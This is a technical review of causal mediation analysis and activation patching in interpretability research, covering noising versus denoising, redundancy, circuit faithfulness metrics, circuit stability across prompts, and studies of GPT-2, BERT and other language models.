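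Some epidemiologists avoid the assumption by redefining the effects. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* describes how they imagine dividing the treatment into two components that could be given separately, one acting on the mediator and the other directly on the outcome. For a real drug, this could require two new drugs that nobody has made. In a network, we can feed one prompt to a chosen path and another to the rest, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do when they give each occurrence of the input its own label.

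The problem also arises with sampled text. Unless someone has saved the sampler's noise so that both models can be run with it, comparing the original and edited models is like comparing the two arms of a trial, where each patient receives only one of the treatments.

### What "through this component" leaves open

Being able to rerun the network gives us all four outputs, clean, denoised, noised and corrupted, without any statistical assumption. It doesn't give us a unique way to divide the total effect. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* sets out two divisions, which in the notation used here are

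TE = PDE + NIE

TE = TDE + PIE

TDE is the total direct effect, Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)), which measures the effect of changing everything except the component, which keeps its clean value. The two divisions agree only if there is no interaction. In the toy network that multiplies its inputs, the whole effect passes through the component according to the first equation and around it according to the second, though every number in both is exact.

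Vaidyanathan and colleagues give an example from epidemiology, a study of the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in which alcohol appeared to promote infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones. Alcohol has no single effect that holds regardless of age, so more precise measurements would not find one. In a transformer, an analyst could split the interaction evenly and credit the component with PIE + INT/2, the average of the noising and denoising results. But that split is a convention and would hide the disagreement between the two results, so it seems better to report both.

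### Mediation as a three-variable chain

Geiger and colleagues give a short argument that mediation analysis is a special case of causal abstraction. It starts with a change of input from x to x′ and a set of neurons H that might mediate the effect of that change.

1. Treat the network's input as one variable, X, the neurons in H as another, Z, and the output as a third, Y. Put all other neurons in the group to ignore.
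2. Remove the ignored neurons by substituting their functions into the functions that use them. This leaves a model with three variables, which is an abstraction of the network whatever H is. In general, Y depends on X as well as Z, because some information gets past H.
3. Suppose that Y depends only on Z. The model is then a chain, X → Z → Y. If we run x′ but give Z its value on x, the output must be the one that x produces. The indirect effect, which Geiger and colleagues define as the NIE with x′ as the clean input, therefore equals the total effect, and H mediates the change completely.

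A chain guarantees complete mediation for every change of input, but a network that isn't a chain can still show complete mediation for one change. In the multiplying network, the component completely mediates the change from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, with an NIE and a total effect of 1, although the output also depends on the bypass. The reverse change shows this dependence because its total effect is −1 and its NIE is 0. Using mediation results as evidence for a chain therefore requires testing both directions and many inputs.

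Few individual components could pass this test. The residual stream always bypasses an attention head, so the head's three-variable model normally keeps the direct arrow from X to Y. That model is still an exact abstraction, but only because the function for Y contains the rest of the network. It would be exact for any head, so its accuracy is not evidence about what a particular head does.

It is more useful to measure how badly the chain fits, which we can do by running the network on x′ with Z set to its value on x. The chain predicts the same output as on x, and the network's actual output differs from this by Y(x′, Z(x)) − Y(x), the pure direct effect. So in this case, mediation analysts already measure the error of an approximate abstraction. Subtracting this error from the total effect gives the NIE, which still includes the interaction.

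The two approaches therefore share a mathematical language, which Geiger and colleagues extend to many other methods. For instance, they represent an ablation as a model with an input, an output and a switch that records whether the experimenter has disabled the component. They add that ablation studies try to find out whether a network uses a concept, not how. Much the same is true of the chain in mediation analysis, so its results aren't evidence for an algorithm with named variables just because both fit the same definition.

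### Activations and concepts

Geiger and colleagues are optimistic about this kind of research because the variables of a network, unlike those of the weather or an economy, can be measured and manipulated "with perfect precision and accuracy". They conclude that researchers can use experiments to hold claims about a network's structure to the highest standard of falsification. Joshi and colleagues seem to take the opposite view in their ICML 2026 paper, where they call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable.

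Joshi and colleagues consider a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have output if its activations at layer 5 had been those for "The Colosseum is in". They argue that activation patching performs only the action step of this counterfactual calculation. Abduction would require inferring what else about the model's internal state, beyond the recorded activations, led to "Paris", and prediction would require holding that fixed. They say that this takes a structural causal model, which patching alone does not supply.

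This objection seems mistaken for a deterministic forward pass. The network is the structural causal model and abduction is trivial, so running the Eiffel Tower prompt with the other prompt's layer 5 activations completes all three steps. Joshi and colleagues describe the question of when patching coincides with a true counterfactual as open, but for activations and logits it always does.

Asking what the model would have said if it had taken the Eiffel Tower to be in Rome is different, because no activation is labelled with that belief. We could patch the whole of layer 5, patch a subspace that DAS has found, or add a vector that pushes the model towards Roman answers. Each experiment has an exact result, but the results may differ, and we can't tell from the weights which experiment changed only that belief. Patching the whole layer, for example, may make the model answer as if someone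 had asked about the Colosseum.

Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that we can't tell apart with the available evidence. They compare this to having two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which we can distinguish with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in a dataset, no analysis of that dataset can show which of them a direction in activation space represents. To find out, we need texts in which one changes without the other.

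Even if a classifier can read a concept from a model's activations, the model may not rely on that concept. Joshi and colleagues describe research on BERT, an early transformer, in which a simple classifier identified parts of speech from the activations with over 97% accuracy. When other researchers removed the information such classifiers use, BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

One side is mainly talking about activations and the other about concepts. Geiger and colleagues don't assume that the right concepts are obvious, since they treat any division of a network into features as a hypothesis that experiments can refute. But refuting a hypothesis is easier than ruling out all its alternatives. A single failed swap can count against an algorithm, however many swaps succeeded before it. Perfect measurements make such failures easy to trust, but they don't reduce the number of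 algorithms and alignments that would pass every test so far.

Joshi and colleagues also do not count DAS as a counterfactual method, because it tests a pattern across many pairs of inputs. IIA is indeed an average over many pairs, but each swap in that average is an exact counterfactual about one base input.

It is harder to say how far the wording of papers goes beyond their evidence. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take roughly half the claims to mean more than the methods had established. Papers commonly reported a patching result as "the circuit" for a behaviour. Joshi and colleagues blame the field's unsettled terminology and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

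### When several causes are each enough

Even exact counterfactuals about activations can be misleading about causes. Mueller traces the difficulty to the philosopher David Lewis's definition of causal dependence, under which one event depends on another if it would have happened with the other but not without it. Most ablation studies apply this test to one component at a time.

In a standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by Lewis's test its breaking depends on neither throw. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and the toy network that takes the maximum of its inputs has the same structure.

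Mueller accepts the advice of Heimersheim and Nanda to patch in both directions, and extends it to cases without matched prompts by ablating a component where it is active and injecting a high activation where it is not. This finds both causes in the simple case of two redundant causes, but it can fail if the output also depends on a third component. Suppose the output is 1 only if C is 1 and at least one of A₁ and A₂ is 1, and all three are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Noising A₁ changes nothing because A₂ is still 1, and denoising A₁ changes nothing because C is still 0. We would have to patch A₁ together with another component to discover that it matters.

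Trying every combination of components is impossible in a large network, so Mueller suggests building up a set step by step with greedy searches and using more varied data. For example, one neuron might respond to geographical terms and another to political terms, and both might help the model predict country names. They may look redundant on questions that contain both kinds of term, but questions about rivers would distinguish them.

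Causal abstraction offers another way to find redundant components. If an algorithm joins two variables with "or", it predicts that swapping either one alone will leave the output unchanged, while swapping both will change it. Seeing no effect from a single swap then counts as a successful prediction. But this only helps an analyst who already suspects that the two components are redundant.

One could object that contributions in a neural network come in degrees, so a redundant component will usually still have a small effect. Mueller partly agrees. He says contributions generally add up, which makes each one visible, and that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model when he wrote. Researchers had found only related cases, such as backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. These are easier to find because one can ablate the known components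 and see which others begin to have an effect.

He still thinks the problem is serious, because researchers usually keep only components whose effect exceeds some threshold, and so still treat small effects as zero. He also does not accept that a quick search justifies missing a few components, because if networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the search will systematically miss the more redundant kinds.

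### Dependence that does not carry over

The other problem Mueller raises is that counterfactual dependence is not transitive along a chain of causes. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, and the hiker ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved.

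A network can do the same with two components. Let B copy A, and let the output be B − A. Changing A from 1 to 0 changes B, and changing B while A stays at 1 changes the output. But changing A and letting B update leaves the output at 0. Raising A from 0 to 1 has an effect of +1 through B and a direct effect of −1, and mediation analysis would detect both if we tested B as a mediator. If we first screened components by their total effect on the output, we would discard A before running that test.

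Halpern, who also worked on the theory of causal abstraction, showed that dependence does carry over if A can produce every value of B and every path from A to the outcome goes through B. Mueller expects these conditions to fail for most neurons and heads, because many other components influence B and many paths avoid it. If B were the entire residual stream, every path could go through it, but the stream contains too much to interpret as one variable.

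Mueller shows what this can hide using Pythia 70M, a small language model that predicts "4" after list items numbered 1, 2 and 3. Earlier researchers had mapped the features involved with a tool that rewrites activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Their map included a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence, but no features leading into it. Mueller repeated the analysis with that feature's activation as the outcome instead of the model's final answer. He found features in the first layer that detect particular numbers, followed by features for lists of numbers and then for increasing sequences.

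Mueller advises keeping some components that affect only later components, and reading each arrow in a circuit as a claim about only the two components it connects. It is difficult to know how many such components to keep. The same analysis also found features that respond to numbers inside citations, probably because the test data contained many citations. Mueller would give these features low priority and use more varied data to filter them out, though this could remove a feature that matters only on a few kinds of text.

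## Patching experiments in language models

### Gender bias

Vig and colleagues chose gender bias as their first test of mediation analysis in language models. They used base prompts such as "The nurse said that". For each prompt, they divided the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype, here "he", by the probability of the other pronoun. In one example the probabilities were 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed them to 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The researchers defined the total effect as the proportional increase in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

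"Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis" combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions and tested several sizes of GPT-2, OpenAI's family of language models. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, the average total effect was 112. With random weights it was 0.12, so the bias comes from training.

To find the neurons responsible, Vig and colleagues copied activations at the profession's position from the "man" run into the "nurse" run. This measures the pure indirect effect (PIE), which they call the natural indirect effect. The effects of the individual neurons in GPT-2 small added up to only 4.0, while changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. They concluded that neurons amplify each other's effects.

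Some of this gap could come from how the score is calculated. If each of 100 neurons raised the ratio by 5%, their separate effects would add up to 500%. Together they would multiply the ratio by 1.05^100, or about 130, even though their contributions to the logit difference add. So the gap is not good evidence that the neurons interact inside the network.

The attention-head experiments used prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with "was caring" and "was screaming" as the possible continuations. The intervention changed "she" to "he". The sum of the heads' separate effects differed from their joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model. The total effect in GPT-2 small was only about 0.25, and for changes this small, adding contributions gives nearly the same result as multiplying them.

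Changing ten of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of changing all of them. Many of the other 134 reduced the effect, so the strongest ten could match the total when changed without them. For these experiments, Vig and colleagues dropped sentences with a negative total effect and the quarter of the rest with the smallest effects, which left 87 of 160 for GPT-2 small. The average total effect was 0.249 on those 87 sentences and 0.115 on all 160.

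### Factual recall and editing

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where a model recalls a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". For the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". They then restored clean activations and measured how far the probability of the right answer recovered. This method, which they call causal tracing, is a form of denoising, so it measures the PIE.

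The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of them. Restoring it in the last layers at the token just before the answer also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because the model has nearly finished its computation there. When restored separately at the subject's last token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs 1.6.

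Since the high PIE at layer 15 may be due to earlier layers, Meng and colleagues restored the stream again while freezing the MLP layers at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring the lowest layers now had almost no effect, while restoring higher layers worked nearly as well as before. This supports an essential role for the middle MLP layers better than the original trace did. Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers take in a representation of the subject and add its properties to the stream, and that attention later moves those properties to the end of the prompt.

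"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested the idea that MLP layers store facts by editing their weights. Its method, ROME, treats a weight matrix in one MLP layer as a lookup table. It finds the vector that represents the subject and changes the matrix so that this vector retrieves a new property, such as being in Paris. On a set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the requested answer 99.8% of the time. But ordinary further training of a single layer achieved 99.6%, so the success rate alone is weak evidence of where the model had stored the facts.

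In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether edits work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects, as they should if tracing finds where a fact is stored. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact, they traced the MLP layers and used ROME to edit several of them in separate trials. Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range usually edited.

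At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. In most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

These numbers partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average success score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. That leaves little variation within a layer for tracing to predict, and most of the 94.7% probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the others. Hase and colleagues found a relationship when they changed the editing task to resemble tracing, by training the edited layer to produce the right answer from a noised subject. Even then, the choice of layer predicted success much better than tracing did.

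The traces may still be correct despite these results. Tracing finds activations that are sufficient to restore an answer, while an edit succeeds wherever new weights can override the answer, and a network may have many such places. A successful edit therefore does not confirm a claim about where a fact is stored, and a trace is a poor guide to which layer to edit.

### The IOI circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues tried to trace one behaviour, indirect object identification, through GPT-2 small from the prompt to the logits. On prompts from 15 templates, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Their altered prompts kept the template but used three unrelated names, as in "Charlie and Anna went out; Peter gave a drink to".

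Path patching first identified the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on backwards through the model. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. The table describes what each group does on "John and Mary went out; John gave a drink to".

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy the first "John" to the position after it |
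| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | 4 | Detect the same thing by using the copy from the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Bring this information to the final position and steer later heads away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
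| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over from the name movers if those are removed |

Together, the groups carry out a simple algorithm: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left.

Path patching showed which heads matter, but Wang and colleagues needed other tests to find out what those heads do. To check that the name movers copy names, they calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the head's top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also tested whether the induction and duplicate token heads pass on the repeated name itself or its position. Patching in outputs from sentences where only the position differed lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. When only the name differed, the drop was less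 than 8% as large, so these heads mainly pass on the position.

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%. They repeated path patching with those heads removed and found backup heads that now had a direct effect on the logits. They picked the eight strongest, of which only four closely resemble name movers. They suspect that the redundancy comes from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

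"Interpretability in the Wild" tested its circuit as a whole by replacing the output of every head outside it with an average over the altered prompts. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference, a measure called faithfulness. But a smaller circuit without any backup or negative heads scored about as well, so high faithfulness doesn't show that a circuit contains all the parts the model uses.

A complete circuit should also keep matching the model when the same heads are removed from both. The circuit still matched when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups of heads. But a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal left the circuit and model up to 3.09 apart in logit difference, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers, although the model cannot do the task when all MLP layers after the first are removed.

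The circuit helped Wang and colleagues predict a failure on new prompts. Since the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the model scored the wrong name higher 23% of the time, compared with less than 1% on ordinary prompts. When the added sentence was about John, whose name was already repeated, the error rate was 0.4%, which suggests that adding a sentence isn't enough to cause the errors. They acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

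### Noising and denoising rank different heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured PIE and NIE for every attention head in several models and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means noising and denoising rank the heads in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation of NIE and PIE |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
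| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the subject-verb task, the original and corrupted prompts differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural. Greater-Than prompts, such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", should be completed with a later year, and the corrupted version ends the first year in 01. The correlation is high where the original and corrupted prompts are very similar, as we would expect from the formula for INT. The two IOI rows for GPT-2 small show how far the correlation can fall when only the corrupted prompts change.

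The head with the highest PIE on IOI is L9H9, a name mover in layer 9 (L stands for the layer and H for the head). On 1,000 pairs of prompts with unrelated names, its average effects on the logit difference were

PIE = 2.575

INT = −2.281

NIE = 2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294

Adding L9H9's clean output to a corrupted run raises the logit difference by more than 2.5. Removing it from a clean run lowers the difference by only about 0.3, because the rest of the network compensates. An analyst who only used noising would conclude that L9H9 is a minor component. Noising is even more misleading for L9H6, another name mover. It ranks second of 144 by PIE, but its NIE is −0.473, so removing it from a clean run improves the answer on average.

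Part of the compensation for the name movers comes from the negative name mover L10H7, which normally counteracts them. In a clean run, it lowers the logit difference by 1.25, but once all three name movers are noised, it raises the difference by 0.27.

The ranges below cover all the heads in each group.

| Group | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 0.82 to 2.58 | −2.28 to −0.44 | −0.47 to 0.38 |
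| Backup name movers | −0.36 to 0.48 | −0.37 to 0.18 | −0.36 to 0.34 |
| Negative name movers | −1.61 to −0.85 | 0.02 to 0.37 | −1.25 to −0.83 |
| S-inhibition | −0.02 to 0.25 | 0.38 to 1.24 | 0.51 to 1.21 |
| Duplicate token | −0.14 to 0.00 | 0.18 to 0.54 | 0.17 to 0.54 |
| Induction | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.11 to 1.06 | 0.11 to 1.08 |
| Previous token | −0.01 to 0.00 | 0.07 to 0.45 | 0.06 to 0.45 |

Ranking heads by NIE misses redundant ones. The four backup heads that resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE, but between 15th and 128th by NIE. PIE gives low ranks to most of the heads that detect the repeated name. All nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads are in the top 26 by NIE, but only one is in the top 26 by PIE. The S-inhibition head L8H6 ranks first by NIE and 133rd by PIE.

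Denoising misses these heads because the corrupted prompt has no repeated name and normally contains neither "John" nor "Mary". An induction head's clean output only points to a position, so later heads can't use it to copy a name that isn't there. L9H9's clean output already contains "Mary", so restoring it is enough.

Of the circuit's 26 heads, 19 are in the top 26 by NIE, 14 are in the top 26 by PIE, and 23 are in at least one of the two lists. Both lists miss the negative name movers and a backup head that favours the wrong name, three heads that a ranking by absolute size would recover. Patching in both directions therefore avoids large omissions with little compute, although each list also includes heads from outside the circuit. The effects also vary a lot across prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE is larger than its average.

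The choice of altered prompt can change which heads rank as important. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues swapped the names instead of replacing them with unrelated ones, none of the four induction heads ranked in the top 26 by NIE, even though L5H5 ranks second with unrelated names.

### Removing several heads together

A head's INT doesn't identify which other components it interacts with. To find out, Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised groups of heads together. Removing the name movers barely changed the NIE of three of the four backup heads that resemble them. The clearest backup was L10H2, whose own INT is close to zero. Its NIE rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were removed. Another backup head, L11H2, went from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

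Heads that depend on one another showed the opposite pattern. In all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head, noising either head made the other matter less. This fits a chain in which one head passes information to the next, and supports Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit.

Redundancy occurs among MLP layers as well as attention heads. On the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, removing one early MLP layer lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and removing only the next layer lowered it by 0.517. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, more than the 0.891 total of the two separate effects.

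In the largest test, noising all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from noising only the 26 heads of the circuit. The same ordering held on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. This happens because the effect of the other 118 heads depends on the state of the circuit. Noising them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already noised, so in that case they had been pushing the output towards the wrong name. The interaction between the circuit and the other heads is the difference between these two effects, −1.44 − 1.08 = −2.52.

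Wang and colleagues report an average logit difference of 3.56 on similar prompts. Taking that as the baseline, noising only the circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, to roughly −1.2, so the model favours the wrong name. Noising every head brings it close to zero, so the model has almost no preference. The drop of 4.75 includes the damage that the remaining heads do when they receive mixed signals, so it doesn't mean that the circuit supplies more than the whole of the model's ability.

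### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

The drop of 1.44 from noising everything outside the circuit also measures faithfulness. The average logit difference is 3.56, so the circuit keeps about 60% of it, whereas Wang and colleagues reported 87%. The two studies tested the same circuit in the same model but used different ablations. Wang and colleagues used average activations and left each circuit head intact only at the positions where it is supposed to act. Vaidyanathan and colleagues took activations from a single altered prompt and patched heads at every position.

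Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied such choices systematically. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. They then retested the IOI circuit:

- Replacing activations with those from a single altered prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages.
- Ablating every position outside the circuit's heads and edges, without regard to where each is supposed to act, also gave lower scores.
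- Ablating the connections between heads gave much higher scores than ablating whole heads. When they kept only the specified connections at the specified positions, the median score was well over 100%.

A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. This is awkward for the IOI circuit, because defining it by connections at specific positions comes closest to what Wang and colleagues claimed.

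The score also depends on whether we average before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. If we average the differences first, the circuit recovers 2/2.05, or 98%, of the full model's logit difference. If we compute a percentage for each prompt and then average, we get 75% and 1,000%, or 538% overall. Wang and colleagues averaged the differences first. Miller and colleagues found that computing percentages first gave substantially higher scores, with some prompts scoring tens of thousands of percent.

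Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that extreme scores like these are mostly harmless because they tend to occur where the full model's effect is small. This probably explains the outliers, but it is less convincing for the middle half of the prompts, where Miller and colleagues found scores spread over as much as 50 percentage points. A circuit can match the model on average and still describe it poorly on many individual prompts.

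An ablation may also add information instead of removing it. In one task, Pythia 2.8B names which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing all activations with averages reduces accuracy to 33%, the rate for guessing. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport reduces it to 0%, because the patched activations point to a wrong answer. The two methods would therefore test circuits on different tasks, since a circuit starts from no information under the first and from false information under the second.

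### Benchmarks with a known answer

Since nobody knows the full circuit for a behaviour in a trained model, researchers often test discovery methods on the compiled Tracr networks, where the program is known. Miller and colleagues show that even there the correct circuit depends on the ablation. One compiled network calculates the fraction of characters so far that are x. It has a connection that carries only the position of each token, which is the same on every prompt. Replacing the connection's activation with zeros destroys that information, so the connection belongs in the circuit under that ablation, but it can be left out if the replacement is its activation from another prompt, because that changes nothing.

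An earlier comparison scored three discovery methods against a circuit defined by setting activations to zero, although the methods swapped activations between prompts or approximated such swaps. Miller and colleagues instead used a circuit defined by swapping activations, and adapted two of the methods to work on connections. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly, so their earlier low scores had little to do with their quality.

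These networks have almost no interaction, which also limits the benchmarks. INT was negligible in 99 of the 129 networks, and even in the other 30 it was zero for nearly half of the cases in which patching a component changed the output. Where INT is zero, patching in the wrong direction can't lower a method's score. A method could therefore score perfectly on such a benchmark and still miss L9H9 or the induction heads in GPT-2.

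### New samples and new wordings

A circuit also depends on the prompts used to find it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat each circuit as an estimate from a sample and ask how much it would vary. They measured the exact NIE of every connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. A typical connection's effect had a standard deviation of about half its mean. Exact measurement is too slow for most searches, so researchers often use edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of all connections together. With these estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

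They then searched for circuits repeatedly in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, using slightly different data each time. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that occur in either. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different outputs.

| Change between searches | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
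|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts with replacement | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their connections. The rows are not fully comparable because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts. Circuits for that task had errors of around 75% in one of the Llama models, so leaving the task out probably lowers the last figure.

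The search settings had even larger effects. For Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections with an overlap of 0.086. Their errors were similar, at 20% and 19%, so low error does not identify a unique circuit. Some of the IOI circuits for that model also barely overlapped, but all of them gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts, so they are better described as failed searches than as rival explanations.

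Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability. If several circuits explain a behaviour equally well, more data won't help, but noise from small samples or rough estimates can in principle be reduced. Wu and colleagues provide some evidence that better estimates help. Their method follows a connection's activation as the input moves in steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and weights each step by how much the activation changes. In searches on different samples of 1,000 prompts, its circuits overlapped at least as much as those of a leading method that weights all steps equally, and often more.

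Some differences between circuits come from the network itself, so better estimates can't remove them. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts in GPT-2 small and compared the circuits across templates. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and almost none between them. Circuits depended on the template in a similar way for IOI and Greater-Than, and in a second model.

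This result and the overlap of 0.799 for paraphrased prompts can both be right, even though they seem to conflict. Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over a whole dataset before selecting a circuit, which can hide differences between individual prompts. They also didn't paraphrase the task on which Wu and colleagues found two nearly separate groups.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. Their own average result does not meet this standard. Meeting it would still not show that the circuit is complete. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems in statistics, notes that researchers have no agreed way to judge whether such an explanation is complete, minimal or general.

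Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find one circuit for an entire task, because people can phrase the task in endless ways. Their evidence comes from small models and three simple tasks, so it doesn't rule out shared circuits elsewhere. Still, it means that a circuit found with 15 templates, like the one for indirect object identification (IOI), needs a new test before anyone uses it to predict what the model will do with another template.

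## Alignment experiments in language models

Even a reliable circuit identifies only the parts that matter for a behaviour. To learn what those parts represent, researchers have run interchange interventions on trained language models, starting with algorithms for small, artificial tasks.

### Logic in BERT

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) studied a version of BERT trained for natural-language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences came from templates with many quantifiers and negations. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". BERT labelled 88% of the test examples correctly, compared with 46% for an LSTM, a simpler network.

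The algorithm that produced the labels compares matching words in the two sentences, then matching phrases, and so on up to the whole sentences. Geiger and colleagues turned each step into a high-level model with one intermediate variable. One variable is the relation between the two object phrases. For example, every "odd idea" is an "idea", but not the reverse. For each variable, they tested dozens of places in BERT, each the activation vector at one layer and token. They swapped whole vectors because distributed alignment search (DAS) did not exist yet.

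Their main measure was stricter than interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). They sampled 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly and ran every swap between them. Then they looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap, in both directions, gave the label the algorithm predicted. For the relation between object phrases, this set contained 38.3% of the examples in BERT and 0.7% in the LSTM. For the other variables, it contained between 5.5% and 21.4% in BERT.

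The LSTM is a weak baseline because it can't do the task, so nobody would expect to find the algorithm in it. A better comparison is with similar algorithms in BERT. When Geiger and colleagues changed which words the variable depends on, no alternative scored higher, but adding the first sentence's subject noun still gave 37.2%. A set also needed only one swap that should change the label, so a large set could consist mostly of swaps with no expected effect. Still, the swaps worked at only a few of the places tested, while classifiers trained to read the relation from the activations succeeded at nearly all of them.

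DAS let researchers look for variables that share a vector with other information. *Interpretability at Scale* applied Boundless DAS to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, as it judged whether an amount lay between two prices. The model's activations fitted an algorithm with two true-or-false variables, one for each end of the price range.

### The MIB benchmark

Such studies are hard to compare because each used its own task, model and measure. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created a shared benchmark with separate tracks for finding circuits and for finding causal variables. Its models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Both tracks use four tasks:

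- indirect object identification (IOI);
- addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits;
- multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, such as what colour a brown box is;
- ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren.

The variable track adds RAVEL, a set of prompts about the country, continent and language of cities. Each prompt comes with fixed source prompts so that everyone runs the same interventions. A hidden test set discourages researchers from tuning their methods to the answers.

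In the circuit track, a method ranks the network's connections by importance. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked connections, patches the others with activations from the source prompt and calculates

f = (circuit's score − score with everything patched) ÷ (full model's score − score with everything patched)

The score is the logit difference between the right answers to the base and source prompts. If f is 0, the circuit recovers nothing, and if f is 1, it favours the right answer as strongly as the full model does. Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the resulting curve, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Outperforming the full model improves a circuit's CPR but worsens its CMD, for which lower is better. CPR therefore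 suits a search for components that help with the task, while CMD suits a search for all components that affect the answer, including those that hurt performance.

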